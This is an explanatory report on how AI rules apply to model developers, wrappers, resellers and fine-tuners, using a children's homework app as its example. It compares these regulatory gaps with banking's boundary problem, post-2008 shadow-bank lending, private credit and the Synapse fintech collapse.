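# AI rules for developers and the companies that deploy: wrappers, resellers and fine-tuners at the edge of regulation

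## Who builds, who deploys and where the rules stop

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and many more turn those models into products. Someone who chats with a shop's website, a banking app or a toy is often talking to a model whose developer is not named on the product. Several AI laws place their main duties on these developers. The companies that make the products may have lighter duties, duties under older privacy or consumer protection laws, or no duties specific to AI.

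Researchers call the whole network the AI supply chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model developers, collected more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, app builders and investors. They attribute the chain's existence to specialised companies working more efficiently than a company that does everything. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) links the chain's recent growth to general-purpose models, which made AI affordable for firms that could not train a large model themselves.

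### A homework helper and its suppliers

Suppose a small company sells a homework helper to the families of twelve-year-olds. When a pupil types a question about fractions, the app adds instructions that the pupil never sees, such as to act as a patient maths tutor and not give the answer away. It sends the question and instructions to a large developer's model through an API, the connection through which one company's software sends requests to a model that another company runs. The reply comes back the same way. An app like this is a wrapper. It adds its own interface, instructions or tools to someone else's model without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training sets).

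Other companies may be involved between the developer and the pupil. A cloud host may run the model on its own machines. A reseller may sell access to it, with or without the developer's permission. A fine-tuner may have changed the model's weights by training it further, for example on marked exercises. An app store puts the product on the pupil's phone. Most real products involve fewer companies, and one company can fill several of these roles. Many laws use "deployer" for whoever puts an AI system to use or offers it to users. Here the deployer is the app company, and perhaps also a school that adopts the app.

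| Company | What it can see | What it can change | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | Its own training and test results; customers' traffic, if the route and the contract allow | The weights, the model's trained refusals, filters on its own service | A customer's account, or a whole model on servers it controls |
| Cloud host | Traffic on its machines, as far as its terms let it keep and read it | Abuse filters, and the list of models on offer | A customer's access to any model |
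| Fine-tuner | Its own training examples and test results | The weights of its own version | Its own version, where it controls the hosting |
| Reseller | Its customers' accounts, and any traffic that passes through its servers | Price, routing, which model replies | Its customers' access |
| App company (the wrapper) | The pupil's account, the full conversation, parents' complaints | Instructions, filters, age check, choice of model | The product, or one pupil's account |
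| App store | The listing, the age rating, reviews | Its listing rules | New downloads |

How much the developer can see varies more than the table shows. When an app calls OpenAI directly, for example, OpenAI logs prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse. Customers with OpenAI's approval can keep their content out of those logs, and they then become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in which automated systems look for misuse across a customer's requests, while OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert.

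When the app goes through a cloud host, the developer may not see any conversations. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs models from many developers on a service called Bedrock. Under AWS's *Data retention* policy, Amazon keeps prompts and replies for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, but it does not pass them to Anthropic. In June 2026, an earlier version of the policy still made sharing data with the developer a condition of access to certain models. A regulator's assumption that the developer can see what happens in a homework app may therefore become wrong within the same year.

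Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. An app company can run one on rented servers or its own hardware, and *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) notes that usage data then becomes hard to collect at scale. The developer also cannot cut off the company's access by closing an account.

Companies further down the chain also lack information. Each company can add hidden instructions to a request, according to *Position is Power* (2025), and each can see only the ones it wrote. The app company also knows little about how the developer trained the model, but in principle it knows the pupil's age, and it is usually the only company in the chain that does.

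### The company, the model or the activity

The regulatory perimeter is the line between the companies and activities that a set of rules covers and those it does not. Where the line falls depends on each rule's trigger, the fact that brings someone under the rule. In AI laws, the trigger is usually a fact about the company, the model, or the activity or use. An invented rule for each kind of trigger shows how the choice changes the outcome for the homework helper.

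*A company that earns more than $1 billion a year from AI must assess the risks of every AI product it sells.* This rule has a company trigger, and financial regulators call such rules entity-based. It covers the developer, probably the cloud host and possibly the owner of the app store, but the reseller, the fine-tuner and the app company are too small. If the developer launched a homework helper, the rule would cover it but not an identical product from a small company.

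*Whoever trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must test it for knowledge useful in making weapons before releasing it.* The model triggers this rule, based on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The rule covers the developer but not the app company, which trained nothing, however many children use its app. Whether it covers the fine-tuner depends on how legislators count operations. The fine-tuner's own training run is tiny, but the rule would cover it too if legislators added the operations the original developer used.

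*Anyone who offers a chatbot to children under 16 must check their ages and have a plan for signs of self-harm.* This is an activity-based rule because it has an activity trigger, offering a chatbot to children. It applies to the app company whatever its size or revenue, and to the developer only if it offers a chatbot to children itself. It doesn't apply to the cloud host or the reseller, since they supply other businesses. A loose reading of "offers" might include the app store.

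Statutes often combine triggers, such as a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The three triggers suit different harms, so none is right in general.

### Harm from the model and harm from the product

Some dangers arise in training and are present in every product that uses the model. If a model can explain how to make a chemical weapon, then a homework helper, a customer-service bot and a coding tool that call it all carry that danger. The developer is the company best able to find and reduce it. A law that makes the developer test the model and train it to refuse such requests also benefits the pupil using the homework helper, even though the law places no duty on the company that built that wrapper.

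Other dangers come from the product's audience, the instructions it gives the model, or its lack of an age check. A frank answer about how to kiss someone is unremarkable when an adult asks, but it is a failure in a maths app for twelve-year-olds, even if nothing went wrong in the model's training.

*MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) gives evidence of both. The three researchers, who work for Singapore's Government Technology Agency, began with logs from school chatbots: 26,525 prompts from a general teaching bot and 282 from one science class. Pupils had asked about sex, pickpocketing a teacher and building a bomb. One wrote, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" When another asked for pornographic websites, the chatbot listed some.

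The researchers then wrote 299 questions that a child might ask but that a model should not simply answer, and put them to six models under four sets of app instructions. When told only that it was a teaching assistant for children, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3% of the questions. When told to help twelve-year-olds with maths, guide them step by step and answer nothing irrelevant, it refused 97.0%. The model's weights were the same in both runs, so the whole difference came from a few sentences that an app company would write. No duty on the developer to test its model would have caught a badly written version of those sentences.

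The same experiment also compared two versions of one model under the stricter instructions. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B refused 92.6% of the questions, while a version that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained further to imitate its own reasoning model, R1, refused 22.4%. An app company could therefore write the right instructions and still end up with an unsuitable product because another company had changed the underlying model.

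These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would score differently. The measure is also flawed, because it counted any substantial answer as a failure, even a suitable one. When the instructions added that answers should be safe and appropriate for a twelve-year-old, all six models refused *less* often, probably because a model told to answer suitably will sometimes answer. The child safety experts in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) objected on similar grounds to using refusal as a baseline for safety. Their findings include a case in which a teenager mentions failing a test and, some turns later, asks for the tallest bridges in the city. The chatbot answers correctly and includes no prohibited content, but the teenager may be worse off. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how safe a product is for children, though they remain good evidence that instructions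 and further training each change a model's behaviour a great deal.

The bridge case also shows that the two kinds of harm can mix, since a better model might have noticed the pattern and a better product might have asked the teenager what was wrong. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes risks that come from the interaction of several companies' components and appear only once the system is in use. Fine-tuning is the other awkward case. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that a company that modifies a model can undo the refusals its developer trained into it, possibly without meaning to, and may lack the information about the original model needed to notice. The developer, for its part, cannot foresee every modification. It still helps to ask which company's decision could have prevented a particular harm, and for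 the missing age check the answer is clear.

Developers try to use contracts to prevent harms from products built on their models. Anthropic tells organisations that serve minors to add safeguards such as age verification, filtering and monitoring, because it considers them "best situated" to understand how their users behave. It says it audits them periodically and may close the accounts of repeat violators. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) go further and bar the API from apps directed at under-18s or likely to be used by them, so the homework helper would need a different supplier. Such terms act as private regulation, and a conscientious developer may enforce them well. But they vary between developers, who can rewrite them, and enforcement is weakest where the developer cannot see the conversations.

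### The boundary problem in finance

Banking has been regulated for much longer than AI, and economists have studied what happens at the edges of its rules. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, the British economist Charles Goodhart (2008) argued that effective regulation, "one that actually bites", penalises firms inside the boundary relative to those just outside and so pushes business across it. He set out the argument at length in an appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report he wrote with four other economists after the 2008 crisis.

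An effective rule stops a bank from doing something it would otherwise do, which usually lowers its return on capital. Close substitutes that the rule doesn't cover then offer better returns, so money and customers move to them. Banks also open connected businesses beyond the rule's reach to share in those returns. Before 2007, many used structured investment vehicles, legally separate companies that held loans and securities off the bank's own books. When the crisis came, creditors fled from less protected firms to more protected ones, and much of the risk that had supposedly left the banks came back to them.

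A shadow bank is a lender or other financial firm that does some of what banks do without being regulated as a bank. Regulatory arbitrage means moving or restructuring an activity so that lighter rules apply while its economic substance stays much the same. Britain had an early case of the boundary problem in 1973 and 1974, when "fringe banks" outside the framework of controls collapsed along with a property boom they had done much to finance. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the better ones, and the Banking Act of 1979 then extended regulation to all banks.

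Several of Goodhart's observations apply quite directly to AI. Where a rule starts to apply at a certain size, firms cluster just below that size, and a compute threshold gives developers the same incentive. Firms outside the rules also tend to depend on regulated firms for payments and lines of credit, much as a wrapper company depends on a developer's API. Goodhart doubted that a regulator could govern the outsiders through their suppliers, because a foreign bank could supply the same services or the outsiders could set up an institution of their own. A wrapper company that dislikes its developer's terms can similarly turn to foreign developers or open-weight models.

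But he did not think regulation had failed whenever business moved outside it. He thought bank regulation aimed to keep the key institutions from overreaching and collapsing, so it was no great loss when business left them for firms that could safely fail. British bank regulators were relieved when foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge London office development. Whether a gap in a law on AI developers matters also depends on the law's purpose. A homework app outside the perimeter does not undermine a law meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of released models, but it is a serious omission if people expect the law to protect children who use chatbots.

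Finance is a useful comparison for these reasons, and because banks and their competitors report enough figures for economists to measure what business moved. The first limit of the comparison is that wrappers exist mainly for commercial reasons. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, conservatively estimate that developing a model as capable as GPT-4 costs around $100 million, which is too much for nearly every company that wants to sell a homework helper. Williams and colleagues observe that developers are unlikely to have the capacity or sector knowledge to adapt their models to every trade. Typical products in BSA's *Unpacking the AI Stack* are meeting summaries and shop chatbots that explain a refund policy. BSA is a software trade association that wants light duties for this group, but its examples are easy to believe. Such companies have not moved outside the rules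 for developers, because they were never going to train a model. Measuring arbitrage therefore requires finding companies that changed what they did because of a rule, rather than counting wrappers.

The EU's AI Act gives companies an incentive to avoid fine-tuning. Hacker and colleagues list relying on well-written prompts and outside documents instead as one strategy for companies that face the Act, since a company that leaves the model unmodified arguably avoids the heavier duties of a "provider", the Act's term for a developer. It is hard to say how many companies have followed that advice, because prompting is often cheaper than fine-tuning anyway, and outsiders can't tell whether a company chose it to save money or to avoid the Act.

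## US lending that moved outside bank rules after 2008

It is easier to see how rules moved business in American lending after the 2008 financial crisis. Most of the new rules and penalties fell on banks, while other lenders kept offering many of the same loans. A federal record also covers the vast majority of home loan applications and identifies the lender, so economists could see which lenders pulled back, where, and who replaced them.

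Three lessons from the period may apply to AI. A large share of an activity can move outside the rules in less than a decade. The firms that take it over may still depend on regulated firms or the state for something they cannot supply themselves. Regulated firms can still lose money on the activity after it has moved, through loans and guarantees. The evidence on whether the move did any harm is mixed.

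### Who makes the mortgage

American banks take deposits and can keep the home loans they make until borrowers repay them. Shadow banks make home loans without taking deposits, usually selling each loan within weeks and then making another. Their main buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy standard home loans. Shadow banks also make many loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a public agency that helps people with low credit scores and small down payments.

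*Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) reports that shadow banks' share of new US mortgages rose from roughly 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015, and their share of FHA loans from about 45% to 75%. Part of the growth came from fintech lenders, which handle nearly the whole application online and whose share of all new mortgages rose from about 3% to 12%. The largest was Quicken Loans, whose customers could get approval and a fixed interest rate without dealing with a person.

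The starting point exaggerates the growth a little, because some of it was a recovery. Shadow banks were already large before the crisis, when Countrywide alone made more than half of the loans that came from the biggest of them. Many collapsed or sold themselves to banks after investors stopped buying risky mortgages in 2007, and shadow banks' share among the 50 largest lenders fell to roughly 15% in the depths of the recession. But most of the increase came after 2011, well after the panic and just as the new rules for banks were arriving.

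### Counties with more and less exposure

New rules and online lending spread over the same years, so the national trend can't separate them. Buchak and colleagues therefore compared counties. They picked four burdens that fell mainly on banks and worked out how heavily each one bore on the banks that had been lending in a county in 2008. For most of the burdens the calculation was a weighted average:

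exposure of a county = sum, over its banks, of (the bank's share of the county's 2008 mortgages × the burden on that bank)

If a bank with 40% of a county's mortgages later paid $10 billion in legal settlements and no other bank there paid anything, the county's exposure to lawsuits would be $4 billion. The economists checked whether shadow banks had gained more market share by 2015 in counties with greater exposure. The table shows the extra gain in a county whose exposure was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average).

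| Burden on banks | What changed | Extra gain in shadow banks' market share | Extra growth in their lending, as a share of all 2008 lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital requirements | Banks had to fund more of their business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses | 3.4 points | 3.4% |
| Mortgage servicing rights | A 2013 rule made it costlier for a bank to hold the right to collect borrowers' payments for a fee | 1.9 points | 1.9% |
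| Lawsuits | Lenders paid settlements over their conduct before and during the crisis | 2.0 points | 6.5% |
| Closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision | Stricter agencies took over the banks of a lax regulator in 2011 | 1.2 points | 5.2% |

For comparison, in the average county, shadow banks' share rose by about 20 points and their lending grew by about 27%. The last column matters because shadow banks' share can rise without any new lending if banks leave. Shadow banks did lend more where banks were under more pressure, but they filled only part of the gap.

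Stronger economies in some counties would not easily explain the difference, because a local boom should help banks and shadow banks alike, and the study measures how one group did relative to the other. The timing is also consistent with regulation as the cause. The shadow banks' share jumped in 2013 in the counties most exposed to the rule on servicing rights, which regulators finalised that year, and in 2011 in those most exposed to the closure of the lax regulator.

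The evidence on capital is harder to interpret. Banks that lost the most capital between 2006 and 2008 had the most to rebuild, so the economists used those losses to isolate the effect of rebuilding. Shadow banks again gained more where banks had more capital to rebuild. But banks with large losses might have cut their lending even if capital requirements had not risen, so this test doesn't entirely separate the effect of the requirements from the effect of the losses.

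The lawsuits were also an odd kind of regulation, since they punished past conduct. Banks were the target in 98% of the cases the economists found, largely because most of the surviving lenders were banks, and a shadow bank that went bankrupt in 2007 could not pay a settlement in 2012.

### Splitting the growth between rules and technology

Adding up the table's rows would not give a national total, because several burdens may have hit the same bank and the comparison shows only differences between counties. To estimate how much of the whole shift came from regulation, Buchak and colleagues built a model in which banks, fintech lenders and conventional shadow banks compete for each borrower.

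A borrower's benefit from a loan is *u* = −*αr* + *q* + *ε*, where *r* is the interest rate, *α* is how much borrowers mind paying more, *q* is the quality and convenience of that type of lender, and *ε* is personal taste, such as a preference for a nearby branch. Borrowers take the loan with the highest *u*. Regulation is represented by *γ*, which scales down the chance that a bank can make a given loan. It is always 1 for shadow banks. For banks, it is set to 1 in 2008 and can change afterwards.

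Comparing a typical bank (*b*) with a typical conventional shadow bank (*n*) then gives a simple relation between their market shares, *s*:

ln(*s*_b / *s*_n) = ln *γ* − *α*(*r*_b − *r*_n) + (*q*_b − *q*_n)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank and a shadow bank charge the same rate throughout. The bank makes twice as many loans as the shadow bank in 2008, but only one and a half times as many in 2015. If the difference in quality hasn't changed, *γ* must have fallen from 1 to 0.75. The bank behaves as though regulation kept it out of a quarter of the loans it would otherwise have won.

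The model treats technology similarly. Fintech lenders and conventional shadow banks face the same rules, so *γ* doesn't affect a comparison between them. Yet fintech lenders gained customers while charging 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more. In the model, only a rise in their quality can explain that.

The economists then simulated the period, changing one factor at a time. If the regulatory burden and fintech quality both stay at their 2008 levels, shadow banks barely grow. If only the burden rises, they gain about 12 percentage points of market share. If only fintech quality improves, they gain about 6, because fintech lenders take some customers from conventional shadow banks as well as from banks. The actual gain was around 20 points, so the published estimate is that regulation accounts for roughly 60% of the growth and technology for roughly 30%, with a small remainder that the model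 doesn't explain.

The weak point is the assumption that the quality gap between banks and conventional shadow banks stayed the same from 2008 to 2015. The economists infer *γ* from what interest rates and that fixed gap leave unexplained. If customers trusted banks less after the crisis, or if bank managers became less interested in mortgages, the model would wrongly attribute the effect to regulation. If banks' service improved, the model would understate the regulatory burden. The economists also fitted the model only to loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were willing to buy, and had to assume fintech lenders' interest rates for 2008 and 2009.

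Still, the burden inferred from the model starts to rise sharply after 2011, which agrees with the county comparisons even though those use different variation in the data. The direction and timing therefore look solid, but the exact split is less certain.

Conventional shadow banks charged only about three basis points less than banks, too little to win over many customers. Banks seem to have lost business mainly by making fewer loans, rather than by passing the cost of regulation on to borrowers.

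### Where the migration stopped

The shift was also very uneven. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may only buy loans up to a set size, and mortgages above that limit, known as jumbo loans, are much harder to sell. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) reports that shadow banks gained about 30 percentage points of market share among loans below the limit between 2008 and 2017. They made no substantial gains among jumbo loans, where banks kept around 80% of the market or more.

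The banks' share jumps by 30 percentage points at the limit, although borrowers who need slightly more than the limit hardly differ from those who need slightly less. The jump suggests that banks do better with large loans because of funding. Somebody has to hold a jumbo loan for years, and a lender without deposits usually can't. If banks did better only because rich people like dealing with them, their share would rise gradually with loan size.

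The 60% figure needs qualifying, because rules on banks set off a large migration only where shadow banks had somewhere to sell the loans. The economists used a second model to test the effect of raising the government-backed buyers' financing costs by one percentage point. In that model, shadow bank lending fell by $600 billion and bank lending rose by $106 billion. A regulator could therefore have influenced shadow banks substantially through the buyers of their loans.

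Banks can also adapt without leaving the market. When the economists raised the capital requirement to 9% in their model, the lending that banks kept on their own books fell by 88%. Total bank lending fell by only 25%, because banks switched to selling their loans, much as shadow banks do. Shadow banks made up part of the remaining drop, and total mortgage lending fell by 10%. Much of the adjustment took place within regulated firms, so counting new firms outside the rules would miss it. The economists expect that the same increase would cut lending considerably more in Britain, which has no comparable market for selling mortgages.

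### The 2013 guidance on leveraged loans

Loans to companies have no equivalent of Fannie Mae, so lenders outside bank rules had to find money elsewhere, including some from the banks they were replacing.

In March 2013 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already carry a lot of debt. The three US bank regulators wanted banks to take fewer risks with these loans, and hoped this would make the whole financial system safer.

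Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large banks under close supervision. Even those banks cut back only after the regulators clarified the guidance. The agencies published answers to banks' frequent questions in November 2014, more than a year and a half after issuing it.

Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks, which are lenders and funds that take no deposits. Kim and colleagues also found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, "possibly to finance their growing leveraged lending". A fund can use a bank's money for many things, and the economists did not claim to have traced the additional borrowing to leveraged loans.

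Suppose a bank stops lending $100 million to an indebted company and a fund makes the loan instead, using $60 million borrowed from the same bank and $40 million from its investors. The bank's exposure to the company is now indirect and smaller. It is also safer, because the fund's investors lose their $40 million before the bank loses anything. But the bank can still lose money if the company fails, and its supervisor may find that risk harder to see. Kim and colleagues concluded that the guidance reduced banks' leveraged lending, but they thought it less clear that it had achieved its broader aim of reducing the danger these loans pose to financial stability.

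The guidance has been mostly gone since 5 December 2025, when the OCC and the FDIC withdrew both the 2013 text and the 2014 answers. The agencies blamed it for a significant drop in regulated banks' share of leveraged lending and for "pushing this type of lending outside of the regulatory perimeter" (OCC, 2025). They also thought it too broad because it covered some loans to companies with good credit. They had never submitted it to Congress, although the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found that the law required them to.

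*Leveraged Lending* (2025), the OCC bulletin that announced the withdrawal of the earlier guidance, requires banks to follow general principles of safe lending and examiners to judge them in a way that suits the size and risk of their business. The Federal Reserve had not rescinded its version of the guidance when the law firm White & Case described the withdrawal in *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*.

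Regulators can respond to this migration by extending the rules to the firms outside them, as Britain did after its fringe banks collapsed in the 1970s, or by loosening the rules for the firms inside, as the American agencies did. Both responses narrow the difference in treatment that made moving worthwhile, but only extending the rules gives regulators any authority over the firms outside.

### Bank money in private credit

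Much of the lending that left the banks now comes from private credit funds, which raise money from investors and lend it directly to companies. In *When Regulation Reshapes Markets* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, put the American private credit market at about $1.4 trillion. By her figures, banks' share of corporate lending fell from 48% in 2015 to 29% in 2025, although private credit still makes up only about 10% of what American companies borrow.

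Bowman sees "no mystery" in the cause. She says some post-crisis rules were excessive for the risk involved, so banks cut back. Her explanation is less well established than the mortgage result, because a falling share over ten years doesn't show how much of the fall came from rules, and she was arguing for lower capital requirements at the time. Another law-firm briefing, White & Case's *Migration of corporate lending from banks to private credit*, also points to the capital rules and the leveraged lending guidance, but it relies partly on Bowman's speech.

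By her account, bank lending to nonbank financial firms grew faster than any other category of bank loans over the past decade. Capital rules meant to make banks safer encouraged them to lend to these competitors, because a bank gets more favourable treatment for lending to a private credit fund than for lending directly to a creditworthy company.

In March 2026 the regulators proposed to narrow that difference. Capital rules give each loan a risk weight, and a bank needs capital in proportion to the weighted amount. If the requirement were 10%, a $100 loan with a weight of 100% would need $10 of capital. The proposal would cut the weight to 65% for companies that the bank considers investment grade, meaning unlikely to default, so the same loan would need $6.50. Bowman expects this to help banks win back good corporate customers. But the package would also lower the minimum weights for certain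 securitisations (bundles of loans sold as securities). Experts told American Banker that such changes could make it more attractive for banks to finance private credit (Volkova, 2026, *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties*). That could tie banks more closely to private credit funds, even if some lending returns to banks.

The danger these ties pose is still uncertain. Some recent bankruptcies caused losses for both banks and nonbanks, and investors have been pulling money out of some private credit funds, but banks have kept lending to the funds. Bowman thinks these loans are generally well protected by collateral and that defaults would have to be abnormally high to endanger banks. *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit* (Volkova, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Lisa Cook, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, also saw no additional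 risk to the financial system for the moment but wanted more information about an opaque market.

The regulators' own forms are part of the problem, because banks report their loans to private credit funds under a code that also covers hedge funds, private equity funds and several other kinds of borrower. The Federal Reserve plans to learn more about nonbanks outside its perimeter by making the largest banks report the assets, income and debt of those they lend to. This is a modest version of governing outsiders through their suppliers. Goodhart doubted that approach would work, but a supplier can collect information about its customers much more easily than it can control them.

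### The conduits of 2007

Losses had come back to banks on a much larger scale at the start of the crisis. Banks' structured investment vehicles belonged to a wider group called conduits, which bought assets lasting three to five years with money borrowed from outside investors, mostly for 30 days or less. The banks promised to buy back the conduits' maturing debt at full value if no one else would. Most of these promises did not cover assets that had defaulted, but the definition of default took effect so slowly that investors got their money out first. A bank needed at most a tenth as much capital for this guarantee as it would have needed to hold the assets itself. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, counted $1.3 trillion of conduit debt in July 2007. When investors stopped renewing it that August, the banks had to pay. Only 2.5% of the debt defaulted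 by the end of 2008, and the banks bore losses that the economists estimated at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value.

The conduits are a purer case of arbitrage than the mortgage lenders, because the banks created them and kept the risk. Acharya and colleagues noted that banks in Spain and Portugal, where regulators did not allow the cheap guarantees, sponsored no conduits. Private credit funds, by contrast, are independent firms, and many of their investors have agreed to leave their money in for years. A bank that lends to a fund hasn't promised to cover the fund's investors' losses, so a loss reaches the bank only after using up the investors' money. In each case, who bore the losses depended on the contracts between insiders and outsiders, and very little on which of them had made the loan.

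### Whether the move did harm

The mortgage study does not show that borrowers suffered. People were willing to pay extra for fintech loans, and those with the best credit scores, who could presumably have borrowed anywhere, paid a slightly larger premium than others. Buchak and colleagues interpreted the premium as payment for convenience, but they did not rule out that better data let the lenders identify who would tolerate a higher rate. Among FHA borrowers, who tend to have less money, fintech loans looked slightly cheaper than those of other shadow banks.

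Shadow banks were also more active in counties with higher unemployment and larger Black and Hispanic populations. Regulators and plaintiffs had paid particular attention to how banks treated such borrowers, and banks pulled back from them. Without shadow banks, some of these people might not have found a mortgage. The loans were not obviously worse, either. Among those sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, shadow banks' borrowers fell seriously behind on payments only about 0.02 percentage points more often than similar bank borrowers.

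The economists warned against treating the shift as a problem in itself. Shadow banks don't fund their loans with government-guaranteed deposits, so they may be a better place for mortgage lending as far as banking stability is concerned. This resembles Goodhart's view that business can safely leave the banks if it moves to firms that can fail without endangering the system.

By 2015, government guarantees backed the funding of nearly 80% of fintech lenders' loans, with Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the FHA bearing most of the risk of default. This lending was outside bank regulation, but it still relied on public support, through guarantees on mortgages instead of deposits. Avoiding rules therefore explains only part of the shift away from banks. Public policy added to the banks' regulatory burden, and it also helped create the business of lenders outside the bank rules.

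The evidence on corporate loans conflicts. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks. More recent academic research, summarised in PYMNTS's *OCC Rule Shift Raises Leveraged Lending Risk for Banks and Nonbanks*, found that nonbank loans had fewer covenants, the conditions that let a lender step in when a borrower's finances worsen. It also found that companies that borrowed from nonbanks soon spent more on acquisitions, and that they became riskier. This may be a drawback of the move to nonbanks, or it may be what these companies wanted the money for. Bowman argues that such risky loans belong with investors who know they may lose their money and who can't withdraw it at short notice. On that view, the harmful part of the move is the lending to sound companies that banks could have served just as well.

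### The same tests for AI

To show that a law on AI developers caused business to move, researchers would need something like the comparison between counties. They would compare companies that the law affected heavily with similar ones that it barely affected, before and after it took effect. Even then, technology may explain a good part of the change, as it did for Quicken Loans. The assumption of a fixed quality gap was already doubtful for mortgages between 2008 and 2015, and it would be hard to defend for AI products over even one year because they improve so quickly.

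The jumbo loan example suggests that it helps to look for what firms outside the rules cannot supply for themselves. Most wrappers depend on someone else for a capable model, as shadow banks did for long-term funding. A rule on the developer can therefore affect the wrappers that rent its model, much as a change at Fannie Mae affects a mortgage lender. Open-weight models weaken this link more than anything in the lending cases, because a company can keep running one without the developer's cooperation, while even a private credit fund needs its bank to renew its loans.

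Losses may spread quite differently in AI. Bank regulators worry that losses at nonbank lenders will reach the banks that have lent to them or guaranteed their debts. A developer usually hasn't guaranteed a wrapper's conduct. If the homework helper gives a twelve-year-old dangerous advice, the harm falls on the child first, and the developer pays only if a court, a statute or a contract requires it. The app company may be too small to pay much, in which case the loss may stay with the user.

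## Synapse: apps that looked like banks and ran on banks

Tens of thousands of Americans who had saved through apps that weren't banks lost access to their money in 2024, and many were still waiting for it two years later. The apps found the customers, a software company called Synapse Financial Technologies kept the records, and chartered banks held the money. This arrangement is the closest financial counterpart to an AI wrapper.

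### From the app to the bank

Yotta, a San Francisco company, ran one of these apps. Customers got a ticket in a daily prize draw for every $25 they kept in a savings account. Yotta told them that federal deposit insurance from the FDIC covered the account and that "you can't lose your money", according to the *Consent Order* (2026), Yotta's settlement with California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI). Customers' account numbers came from Evolve Bank & Trust, an FDIC-insured bank.

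Synapse connected about 100 such apps to four banks. Much of the money sat in "for benefit of" accounts, which pool many people's deposits. A bank generally needed Synapse's ledger to learn how much of a pool belonged to each customer.

| Link in the chain | What it did | Who supervised it |
|---|---|---|
| Yotta, Juno and other apps | Advertised the accounts and dealt with customers | No bank regulator; consumer protection law applied |
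| Synapse Financial Technologies | Ran the software and the ledger | No bank regulator of its own; its partner banks had to oversee it |
| Synapse Brokerage, a subsidiary | Held customers' accounts and directed money between banks | The Securities and Exchange Commission and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator |
| Evolve | Held deposits and processed payments | The Federal Reserve and Arkansas |
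| Lineage Bank | Held pooled money and processed payments | The FDIC and Tennessee |
| AMG National Trust and American Bank | Held deposits; AMG also processed payments and American Bank issued debit cards | The OCC |

In October 2023 Yotta moved its customers from Evolve to Synapse Brokerage. The customers kept their Evolve account numbers, and Yotta called the move "just a change on the backend". On the day of the move, Yotta's chief executive said he did not trust the head of Synapse.

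### How the records came apart

Synapse often sent an app's deposits to one bank and paid its withdrawals from another. Suppose a customer pays $500 into bank A and later withdraws $200 through bank B. Bank B is short $200 until someone transfers it from bank A, which still holds $200 that no longer belongs to the customer. With many apps and four banks, an error in the ledger can leave one bank with a shortfall that nobody can explain.

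Synapse showed signs of trouble before it collapsed. Its audit committee hired the investigations firm Kroll in 2023 to audit and reconcile the ledgers. That autumn, according to Lineage, the bank discovered that Synapse had put about $60 million of customers' money into a reserve account meant to secure Synapse's own obligations. Lineage moved the money into a customer account and ended its contract with Synapse in March 2024.

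Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024 and asked to sell its business for $9.7 million. The sale depended on a settlement with Evolve. That settlement fell through, and on 9 May the buyer refused to proceed. Evolve then told the court that it had lost access to Synapse's computer systems and had had to freeze customers' accounts. The last usable ledger dates from 17 May. A week later Synapse ran out of money and dismissed all its staff, including the engineers who understood the ledger.

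The court then approved Jelena McWilliams, a former chair of the FDIC, as trustee. She had no money to pay a forensic accounting firm or bring back former employees, so the banks had to compare records among themselves. In *Amended Chapter 11 Trustee's Initial Status Report*, McWilliams (2024) reported their first result, which was that customers were owed about $265 million and the banks held about $180 million, leaving nearly a third of the money missing.

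Later estimates put the gap at $65 million to $95 million, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, put it at $60 million to $90 million. The gap seems to have existed before the bankruptcy, but nobody has established its exact size or cause. Evolve blamed Synapse's ledger, which on one day showed about $85 million more in customers' money at Evolve than the $2.7 million the bank said it had received. Yotta accused Evolve of taking the money. A federal judge dismissed Yotta's lawsuit in May 2025, partly because Yotta had not described the alleged fraud in enough detail, and Yotta has appealed (American Banker's *California fines Yotta $1M for deceiving savers*).

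### What customers got back

The banks froze about $219 million in May 2024 and had paid out the vast majority of it by the following February. McWilliams (2025) reported in *Chapter 11 Trustee's Fifteenth Status Report* that AMG had paid out about 99% of what it held and Lineage about 95%. Evolve had made initial payments but declined to give a total. These percentages overstate the recovery because they leave out the money that was already missing from the banks.

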